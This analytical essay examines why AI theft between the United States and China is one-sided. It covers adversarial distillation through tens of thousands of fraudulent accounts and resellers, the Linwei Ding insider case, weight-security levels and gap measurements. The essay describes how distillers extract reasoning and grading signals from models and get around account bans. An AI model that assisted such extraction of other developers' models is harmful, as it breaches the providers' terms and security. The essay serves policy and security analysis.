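# One-sided AI theft between the United States and China: who leads or who is less secure?

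## The one-sided record and its two explanations

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and each country accuses the other of copying, but the charges are lopsided. American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers have used tens of thousands of false accounts to query American models and train rivals on the answers. A San Francisco jury has also convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets while building a business in China. Chinese officials mostly complain that American firms learn from models that Chinese developers give away.

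One possible reason the record is one-sided is that American developers are easy to steal from. Another is that they are ahead, and nobody gains much by stealing from a competitor who is behind. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the leader (the side with the better technology) is currently also the main victim. But they have different implications for what would happen if China took the lead or the two countries drew level.

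### What there is to take

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief who gets the weights therefore has a finished product, and can use it without paying the developer or following its usage limits, or train it further for any purpose. The weights are much less useful for building the next model, because they don't readily show how the model was made, and they lose value when the developer releases a better one. Unless the developer publishes the weights, getting them normally takes a break-in or a disloyal employee.

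The training recipe is a separate target for theft. It covers which data to use and in what order, how to reward a model during training, and which expensive experiments failed. Some of it is written down, but much of it is known only to staff. A thief can apply it to several generations of models, but only with engineers who can understand it and the chips to try it out. Economists call this ability to turn outside knowledge into working technology absorptive capacity.

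Training also depends on chip designs, networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These are worth most to someone building a large computing centre from scratch.

The last item is a model's outputs, which developers sell to the public. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects the outputs without permission.

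*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes how the adversarial kind of distillation works. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, then refines it by making it imitate good solutions and by rewarding it for solving hard problems. A stronger model can help at several points. The distiller can ask it to write practice problems and worked answers, get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, use it to filter errors from training data, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts. CNAS points out that judging whether someone has correctly converted a whole codebase into another programming language takes great ability, unlike grading a sum.

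So outputs can carry a lot of capability from one model to another, but the distiller still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation also involves no break-in. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, and CNAS complains that distillation goes around those defences. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated what they found as a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". Whether that is theft is partly a legal question and partly a political one. The difference between distillation and a break-in matters a great deal for judging how secure a developer is, because a company could have an impregnable network and still lose capability through the outputs it gives customers.

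### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the most detailed charge on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

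Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, and had traced DeepSeek's to particular researchers. Outsiders cannot check that data. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is right, it is evidence about motive, because the side that trails would want whatever model is best at the moment.

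It is much harder to say how much the laboratories gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the stage of training in which DeepSeek's R1 model imitates good solutions. CNAS argues that the total exceeds that figure "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among three companies. This seems too strong, because an equal split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, and the actual split was far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, which at average length would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. That is less than the R1 figure, while MiniMax's share would be far above it.

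These numbers cover only what Anthropic caught on its own service, and other American companies reported similar activity. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of the House China Select Committee that same month about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name who was behind it. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the Chinese companies can properly measure the benefit of distillation, because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

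The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. According to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, most of them in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He named no companies. His worry was partly commercial. He warned that distillers could release products that appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, as reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By July the accusations had become specific. A senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

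The fullest official account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction. The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

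Some details in the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later revisions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy.

The agencies believed Chinese companies were trying to "bridge the technological and performance gaps" between their models and American ones. This supports the idea that the country that is behind steals from the one that leads. But the agencies' remedies are about security. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists among them stricter identity checks on accounts and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with as much usage as a large business. If those measures were missing or weak, American developers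 were easier to exploit than they needed to be.

### An insider, and the question of weights

The clearest proven theft involved an employee. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to prosecutors. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files detailed Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. This technology is used to train large models. The accounts of the case do not mention model weights.

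While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, which require a link to a foreign state. He accepted that Ding had taken the files but found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day short of a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer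 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case fits either explanation. Ding took from the leader what a newcomer in China would most want. But the uploads went on for a year. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China. A developer with stricter rules might have noticed sooner.

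Neither the distillation charges nor the Ding case publicly confirms that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Google's threat researchers warned in September that hackers increasingly target AI companies' property, including weights, but the CNN story that reported the warning, WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, gives no case of a state succeeding. CNAS treats industrial espionage as a separate route by which China seeks to catch up, alongside distillation and evading American controls on chip exports. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers and concludes that models built partly by distilling Western ones serve military and public-security purposes, but using a distilled model does not involve stealing weights.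 A state may have stolen weights without the theft becoming public, since its intelligence service would have every reason to keep it secret.

### China's replies

Chinese officials reject all of this. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's progress in AI reflected its own scientific strength and self-reliance.

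The commerce ministry argued the point at more length in its statement of 9 September, which the Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes extensively. The ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, that distillation is a neutral technique used everywhere, and that American companies abuse their market position by writing sweeping geographic restrictions into their user agreements. These arguments are slightly in tension, since the first denies the charge while the others would excuse it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's warning of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese firms on this pretext.

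The complaint about geography is partly fair, since a Chinese laboratory cannot become a legitimate customer of Anthropic. But it would not fully excuse the laboratories. According to Toner, the companies objected to the purpose of the use, which was to train direct competitors.

In July the ministry countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reported, and in September it added that the Americans' own research reports disclosed the practice. If that is true, capability flows in both directions, but only the flow to China involves deception. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, so an American company can generally distil one without a false account or a reseller. Some of the imbalance in the record therefore comes from what each side chooses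 to publish and sell, and would exist even if companies in both countries were equally willing to steal.

### The two explanations

The public record includes only thefts that someone detected and chose to announce. American companies and agencies have announced many, but a Chinese developer that found an American intruder in its network might well say nothing. Actual theft could therefore be less one-sided than the record suggests.

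With that allowance made, there are two explanations to test:

- The positional explanation is that technology flows by theft towards the side that trails, because only that side gains much by stealing, so if China took the lead the flow would reverse.
- The security explanation is that technology leaks from American developers because they are easier to steal from, so if China took the lead while each country's security posture (how hard its developers are to rob) stayed the same, the flow would not reverse.

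Today's facts cannot show whether the record is one-sided because American developers lead or because they are less secure, since they are ahead on most counts and, on many accounts, also more exposed. The size of both gaps needs measuring. Both explanations could also be partly right. If a Chinese developer took the lead, American companies or spies might try to steal from it and fail. The direction of attempts would then reverse, but the direction of successful thefts would not. Attempts are therefore better evidence of motive, and the success rate is better evidence of security.

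## What counts as leading and what counts as being exposed

Anyone testing the two explanations has to measure how far ahead a country is separately from how hard its developers are to steal from. Both are difficult to measure. Published estimates of the American lead over China in October and November 2026 included 3% and nine months, which are in different units.

A country's position is where it stands against its rival in one layer of AI. A layer is one part of the technology, such as the most capable models or the chips that run them. The side that trails in a layer is the follower there, and the gap is how far it trails. Time is the most useful unit for the gap because theft saves time. A laboratory that steals a method seven months before its own staff would have found it gains up to seven months. Stealing enough to close a 3% gap could save a week or a year, depending on how long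 a 3% improvement would otherwise take.

### How far ahead American models are

Several groups use test results to measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

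The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, estimates an AI model's ability from the test tasks it solves. It assumes that the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI (2026) used this method to rate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, and looked for the American model of about the same ability.

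In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to two Chinese open-weight models. It then found the older closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that did about equally well, and measured how far behind the Chinese models were by counting the months between the releases.

Other groups measure the gap in scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, gives it as a percentage. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, rates them in points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites those points and adds its own estimate.

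| Who made the estimate | What they compared | When | How far China trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models from each country | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top models from each country | October 2026 | About 3% |
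| Artificial Analysis | Top model from each country | November 2026 | 47 points to 65 |
| Tom's Hardware | Likely effect of new American restrictions | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

CAISI's results show that a percentage gap between two models means little by itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one university maths competition. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%, which is about 6% lower in relative terms. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, which is 44% lower by the same measure. An average over tests like these depends mostly on which tests are included. When models from both countries get nearly full marks, the gap between their scores has to be small, even if the better model could do far more on harder tasks.

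This is a reason to be careful with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, which has fallen fast. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then dropped to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily links DeepSeek's September release of V4.1 Flash to the gap's fall to 3%, but it doesn't explain how the analysts calculate the number. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9%.

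The Artificial Analysis scores show a 28% shortfall, only a month after Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%. Some of the difference comes from new tests. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had recently added measures on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up.

The measured gap also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the results DeepSeek published, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did well on its developer's list, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 published tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included private tests that developers are unlikely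 to have trained on. But CAISI also gave equal weight to five subjects, and V4 Pro did badly in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for a much smaller gap.

Even within one subject, the gap varies with the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as an Anthropic model almost seven months old. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The overall gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months UK AISI measured through most of 2025. But two American models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and UK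 AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

Reactions to Kimi K3, which came out in July, differed widely. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Businessweek article, described it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The British and American institutes then tested its ability to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI cautions that its estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than those for other models because it comes from that one test.

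Converting points into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points would equal about seven months. Yet it found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on average but by only four months, probably because the top score rises in jumps. The best American score rose by about 9 points between early November 2025 and late April 2026, so models that were far behind in points were still only a few months behind.

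All of these comparisons use publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs, and adds two months to the American lead to account for this. This is one author's guess, though a sensible one.

The estimate of up to nine months is a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, then assumes that American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies and new defences against distillation will slow those companies down. The forecast has some support, since Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. But the same article cites an Epoch comparison that puts a recent Chinese model six to seven months behind.

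Taken together, the better-designed tests put Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind released American ones in general ability. The percentages are compatible with this gap, since two models can be eight months apart and still score nearly the same on an easy test.

The gap would probably be larger if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. ChinaTalk cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of it. The estimate relies on scarce evidence. If it's roughly right, copying has narrowed the measured gap, so a small gap doesn't show that the follower has little use for what it copies.

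### The lead in each layer

The American lead in chips is larger than the lead in models. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do up to 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. Nvidia's chip also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. ChinaTalk reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a good model can still be trained on poor chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) cites LongCat 2.0, a popular model that the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips.

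China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top. American developers have stronger models but choose not to release their weights. Among small models that people can run on their own machines, the two countries may already be level. Tom's Hardware gives the same score to one from Alibaba and one from Thinking Machines, an American company.

Chinese developers also seem to be ahead on price. A full-length run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low price may only mean that a company is selling at a loss to win customers. But if Chinese engineers have found cheaper ways to run models, American competitors would want to know how.

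Gul expects the lead to split further. He names ByteDance's Seedance as one of the most capable video generators, and suggests that different Chinese companies may pass the American leaders at different things, without any one company ever overtaking them on everything. If he is right, there may never be a clear date on which China takes the lead, and a long period of parity, in which neither side leads overall, is at least as likely as a Chinese lead.

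Electricity is the layer of AI where people most often say China is ahead. China generates about twice as much as the United States. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI policy, accepts the figure but doubts it matters much, because Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity and plentiful power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Plentiful power can help somewhat by making less efficient chips affordable to run.

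A lead attracts thieves only if the follower can take something away and use it. That is possible with chip designs, as the files Linwei Ding took from Google show, and with training methods, but not with a national surplus of electricity. China could therefore lead in several layers of the AI stack without giving American spies much reason to steal from its AI developers.

### The gap that governments believe in

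A government deciding whether to authorise a theft, or to make its companies pay for better security, acts on its own estimate of the gap. That estimate may be wrong, and it may depend little on test scores.

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Measurements had consistently shown the United States ahead over the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or winning.

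She attributes this to other supposed Chinese strengths that people add to the comparison, including talent, electricity, data and how quickly Chinese companies adopt AI. In her view, many of these beliefs come from mistaking a resource for a capability or treating a few striking cases as typical. For example, several prominent researchers have left the United States to work in China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

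Qian is arguing that fear of China shouldn't stop the United States from regulating AI, so she has a reason to make American fears look exaggerated. Her evidence about opinion in Washington is also informal, since it comes from conversations on one trip. Still, other sources fit her account. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His figure is close to what the tests show, so his alarm comes from how much he thinks a lead of that size matters.

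Everyday use may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Bloomberg Businessweek, in the article El Financiero carries, had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a site that worked perfectly, but the job cost $4.08 with one of Alibaba's models and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The Alibaba model was as good for that job and far cheaper, but the test was too easy to show which model was more capable.

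It is harder to know what Chinese officials believe about the gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it was two to three months. Tang Jie, also at Tsinghua, said that China still needed to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems. Neither speaks for the government, and a state newspaper has its own reasons for choosing whom to quote. The officials' view matters because a government that believed its companies were two months behind would see much less to gain from stealing a finished model than one that accepted CAISI's estimate of eight months.

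Both governments could also believe they are behind, if American officials worry about electricity and adoption while Chinese officials worry about chips and frontier models. Each would then have a follower's reasons to steal, but in different layers. So a fair test of the positional explanation has to be based on what the thief believed when it acted. Companies may know better than governments whether they are behind, because a developer can compare its unreleased models with its rivals' products.

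### How hard American developers are to rob

How well a country protects its AI from theft depends on its developers' defences and staff rules, and on the controls the state imposes. The number of thefts also depends on how often people try, so a better measure is the sort of attacker a developer could stop.

RAND, an American research institute, built a scale on this idea in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe how well a developer protects its weights, and each level adds a stronger attacker that the defences should probably stop:

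- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
- Level 3: organised criminal groups, and insiders who abuse their access.
- Level 4: the routine operations of the world's most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: the operations to which the very best of those agencies give top priority.

The difference between level 3 and level 4 matters most for theft between countries. A company at level 3 could keep out criminals and most dishonest employees but still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service that made an ordinary effort to get them.

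American developers probably fall short of the top of this scale. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. It states that AI laboratories face "nation-state threats that exceed what any single company can address alone". The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Their top ten also includes tamper-proof hardware for storing weights and computing methods that protect weights while a model is running, both of which the paper presents as work still to do.

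This is expert judgement and was not based on actual attempts to break into a laboratory. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit if their advice were followed. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The experts also called for standard methods of auditing AI companies and staging realistic attacks on them. Until such methods exist, outsiders will find it hard to check a company's claim to have reached a particular level.

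RAND's scale covers only model weights, and a developer may protect its weights much better or worse than its other secrets. In the Ding case, an insider uploaded files about Google's chip technology for a year. Level 3 is meant to stop that sort of attacker, so Google's protection of those files in 2022 and 2023 was weaker than level 3 requires for weights. This evidence is old and concerns one company, and Google may have tightened its rules since.

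The evidence on distillation is newer and mixed. ChinaTalk describes a September campaign in which Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with American models, more than nine times the total Anthropic reported for three other companies in February. Since then the defences seem to have improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%.

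These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Companies also can't hide everything from paying customers. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and many of the steps the model takes, and a distiller can train on those. American developers can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it completely while they sell access to their best models.

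Chinese developers might have excellent defences or terrible ones. Few people outside China have had a chance to find out.

### Three things people call openness

Arguments about theft often treat American openness as a weakness, but the word can mean at least three things. A developer may publish its weights or methods by choice. Its networks may be easy to penetrate. Or it may operate in an open society, where people travel and change jobs freely, journalists investigate companies and courts try theft cases in public. It's clearer to keep "openness" for the first and call the others "weak security" and "an open society".

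Openness can weaken security. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers learn from American ones partly through ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. But free movement also helps explain why the United States leads. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Openness also makes theft more visible. The public knows what Ding took because prosecutors had to prove it in court.

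A country can produce open-weight models without being an open society. China's political system is closed, but its laboratories publish model weights. American laboratories keep the weights of their most capable models private, although OpenAI and Google have both released weights for weaker ones.

The Chinese companies have commercial reasons for releasing their weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its paid cloud service. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3, but its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot's income from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since the release. Sharma thinks these companies get their real power from being the only ones who can supply their next model. The releases may not continue indefinitely, because China's government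 is reportedly considering export controls on the most advanced weights.

Publishing a model's weights distorts the record of thefts, because it lowers the number of thefts without making the developer any more secure. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. A spy who stole them on the day of the announcement would have had them eleven days before everyone else. After the release, anyone could download the weights for free, so there was no reason to steal them, however good or bad Moonshot's security was.

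A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may still keep its training recipe and its next model secret. An American thief would want those, so Chinese developers' security should be judged by how well they protect them. Counting stolen weights would make almost any open-weight developer look secure, because no one needs to steal weights that are already public.

Epoch AI points out that the gap between American and Chinese models closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed. This overlap complicates the choice between the positional and security explanations for the theft record. Chinese developers may rarely appear in it as victims because they are behind, because they are secure, or because they have already made public what a thief would take.

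Closed Chinese models would help separate these possibilities, and Alibaba has started to produce them. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba sells access to its large Qwen 4 model but has kept the weights private. If other Chinese developers do the same, thefts from China could become more common even if China still trails and its security is no worse than before.

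## The argument that theft pays only for the side that trails

The positional explanation depends on a short argument about what a thief gets out of stealing:

1. Stolen technology is worth the development time it saves the thief.
2. The leader already has technology at least as good, so stealing would save it no time.
3. Stealing costs something, whether or not it works.
4. So only the follower has a reason to steal.

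If the first three claims are true, the fourth follows. The third is hard to dispute, and the second is true almost by definition, as long as "leader" means the leader in the layer the thief is after. The first claim is the most debatable. Theft might have benefits besides saving time, and a follower that is far behind might save less time than one that is close, because it can't use what it steals.

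Distillation shows why a leader gains little from copying. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* points out that developers at the frontier have no better model to distil. They increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems by trial and error and training strengthens whatever worked. This is inefficient, and American companies now use more than half their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese company can skip some of the trial and error by training on solutions an American model has already found. An American company that distilled a weaker Chinese model would mostly collect answers its own model could already give.

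The side that leads overall may still trail in some areas. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that China leads the world in research on making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention technique as an example. American developers could save time by copying the technique, but they didn't need to steal it because DeepSeek published it.

Followers also gain a lot without stealing. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. They can read about methods that American companies have already proven, and by waiting a few months they can buy training data for much less than it cost when it was new. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little computing power to catch up: find better methods and data faster than its rivals, reproduce their innovations, or use their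 models, for instance by training on the outputs. Only some of this breaks anyone's rules. The gain from theft is therefore the time it saves beyond what the follower could have saved honestly.

### A formula for the return to theft

A simple formula expresses the argument:

net return = p × s × g × v − c

- p is the chance that the theft succeeds, which depends mainly on the target's security posture.
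- s is the share of the gap that a successful theft closes.
- g is the gap in months. For a leader it is zero and not negative, because a leader that stole something worse than its own technology could throw it away.
- v is what a month of progress is worth to the thief.
- c is the cost of the attempt, including money, staff time and the risk of punishment.

Suppose that a successful theft closes half the gap (s = 0.5), the follower is six months behind (g = 6), a month is worth 10 (v = 10) and an attempt costs 8 (c = 8). The last two values can be in millions of dollars or any other shared unit. If the target has weak defences and p is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 6 × 10 = 18, which leaves 10 after subtracting the cost. If the target has strong defences and p is 0.2, the expected gain is 6 and the thief loses 2. A leader gains nothing and loses 8, however weak the target's defences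 are.

| Net return to the thief | Weak defences (p = 0.6) | Strong defences (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, six months behind | 10 | −2 |
| Leader | −8 | −8 |

These numbers are illustrative, and only the gap resembles anything anyone has measured. If the other numbers stay the same, stealing from the weakly defended target is worthwhile whenever the gap is more than about 2.7 months, which is true across the whole range Epoch AI measured. Stealing from the strongly defended target is worthwhile only when the gap is more than eight months, so strong defences would have deterred this imaginary thief at Epoch AI's average gap of seven months but not at its widest gap of 14 months.

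Epoch AI's measure is also backward-looking, whereas a thief cares about how long it would need to match today's American models on its own. scaling01 comes closer to this by describing the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. A country short of chips might need nine months to make progress that took its rival six. In the example, a nine-month gap would make even the strongly defended target worth robbing, though only just.

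### When copying is nearly free

A cost of 8 might be reasonable for a break-in, but it is probably too high for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the incentives as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, and companies that successfully distilled American models faced no serious legal or commercial penalty.

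If c falls from 8 to 1 in the example, the follower gains 17 from the weakly defended target and 5 from the strongly defended one. Defenders would have to cut the chance of success to about 3% before a follower six months behind stopped gaining from theft. This helps explain why distillation continued after American companies began to catch it, since those caught usually just had to open new accounts.

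The Just Security article concludes that Washington should increase the penalties in stages. The Commerce Department would first restrict sales of American technology to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The president would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and impose sanctions on the people and resellers involved. The laboratories would face full sanctions only if they carried on. The author wants the government to act, so has a reason to stress how weak the existing penalties are. But the basic point that theft should be made more expensive is sound, and Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that the company now charges for requests even when Claude recognises an attempt at distillation and refuses to answer.

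Copying can also hurt the thief in ways that the victim doesn't cause. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites two reported reasons. One news outlet said that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distilling Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let it surpass Claude.

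The formula supports Zhang's second reason. A theft that closes half of a six-month gap leaves the thief three months behind, and even a perfect theft only brings it level. To take the lead, a follower has to develop something itself, which is harder if copying has taken the staff and money that original research needed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, made a similar point in July 2024, when he said that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation it would "forever be a follower".

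### Why neither explanation gets a share of the credit

Because the formula multiplies position by posture, there is no single way to say how much of the one-sided record comes from the American lead and how much from weak American security.

A leader facing a target with strong defences has an expected gain from theft of zero, before costs. If the leader falls six months behind, the gain rises to 6, and if the target's defences then weaken, it rises to 18. In this order, position accounts for 6 and security for 12. If the defences weaken first, the gain stays at zero, because a leader has nothing to take even from a weakly defended target. When the leader then falls six months behind, the gain rises to 18, and position seems to account for all of it. The start and end points are the same in both cases, so the shares differ only because of the order. The gain has no true split between position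 and security, just as a field's area has no true split between length and width.

In the example, changing either security or who leads can stop the theft, even if the other stays the same. Stronger defences turn the follower's profit of 10 into a loss of 2, while taking the lead leaves the former follower with nothing to gain. So evidence that better security reduces theft is compatible with the positional explanation, and the security explanation could still be right if thieves pursue the best models. The explanations differ on whether Americans would start stealing if they fell behind, which depends on how well Chinese developers defend themselves.

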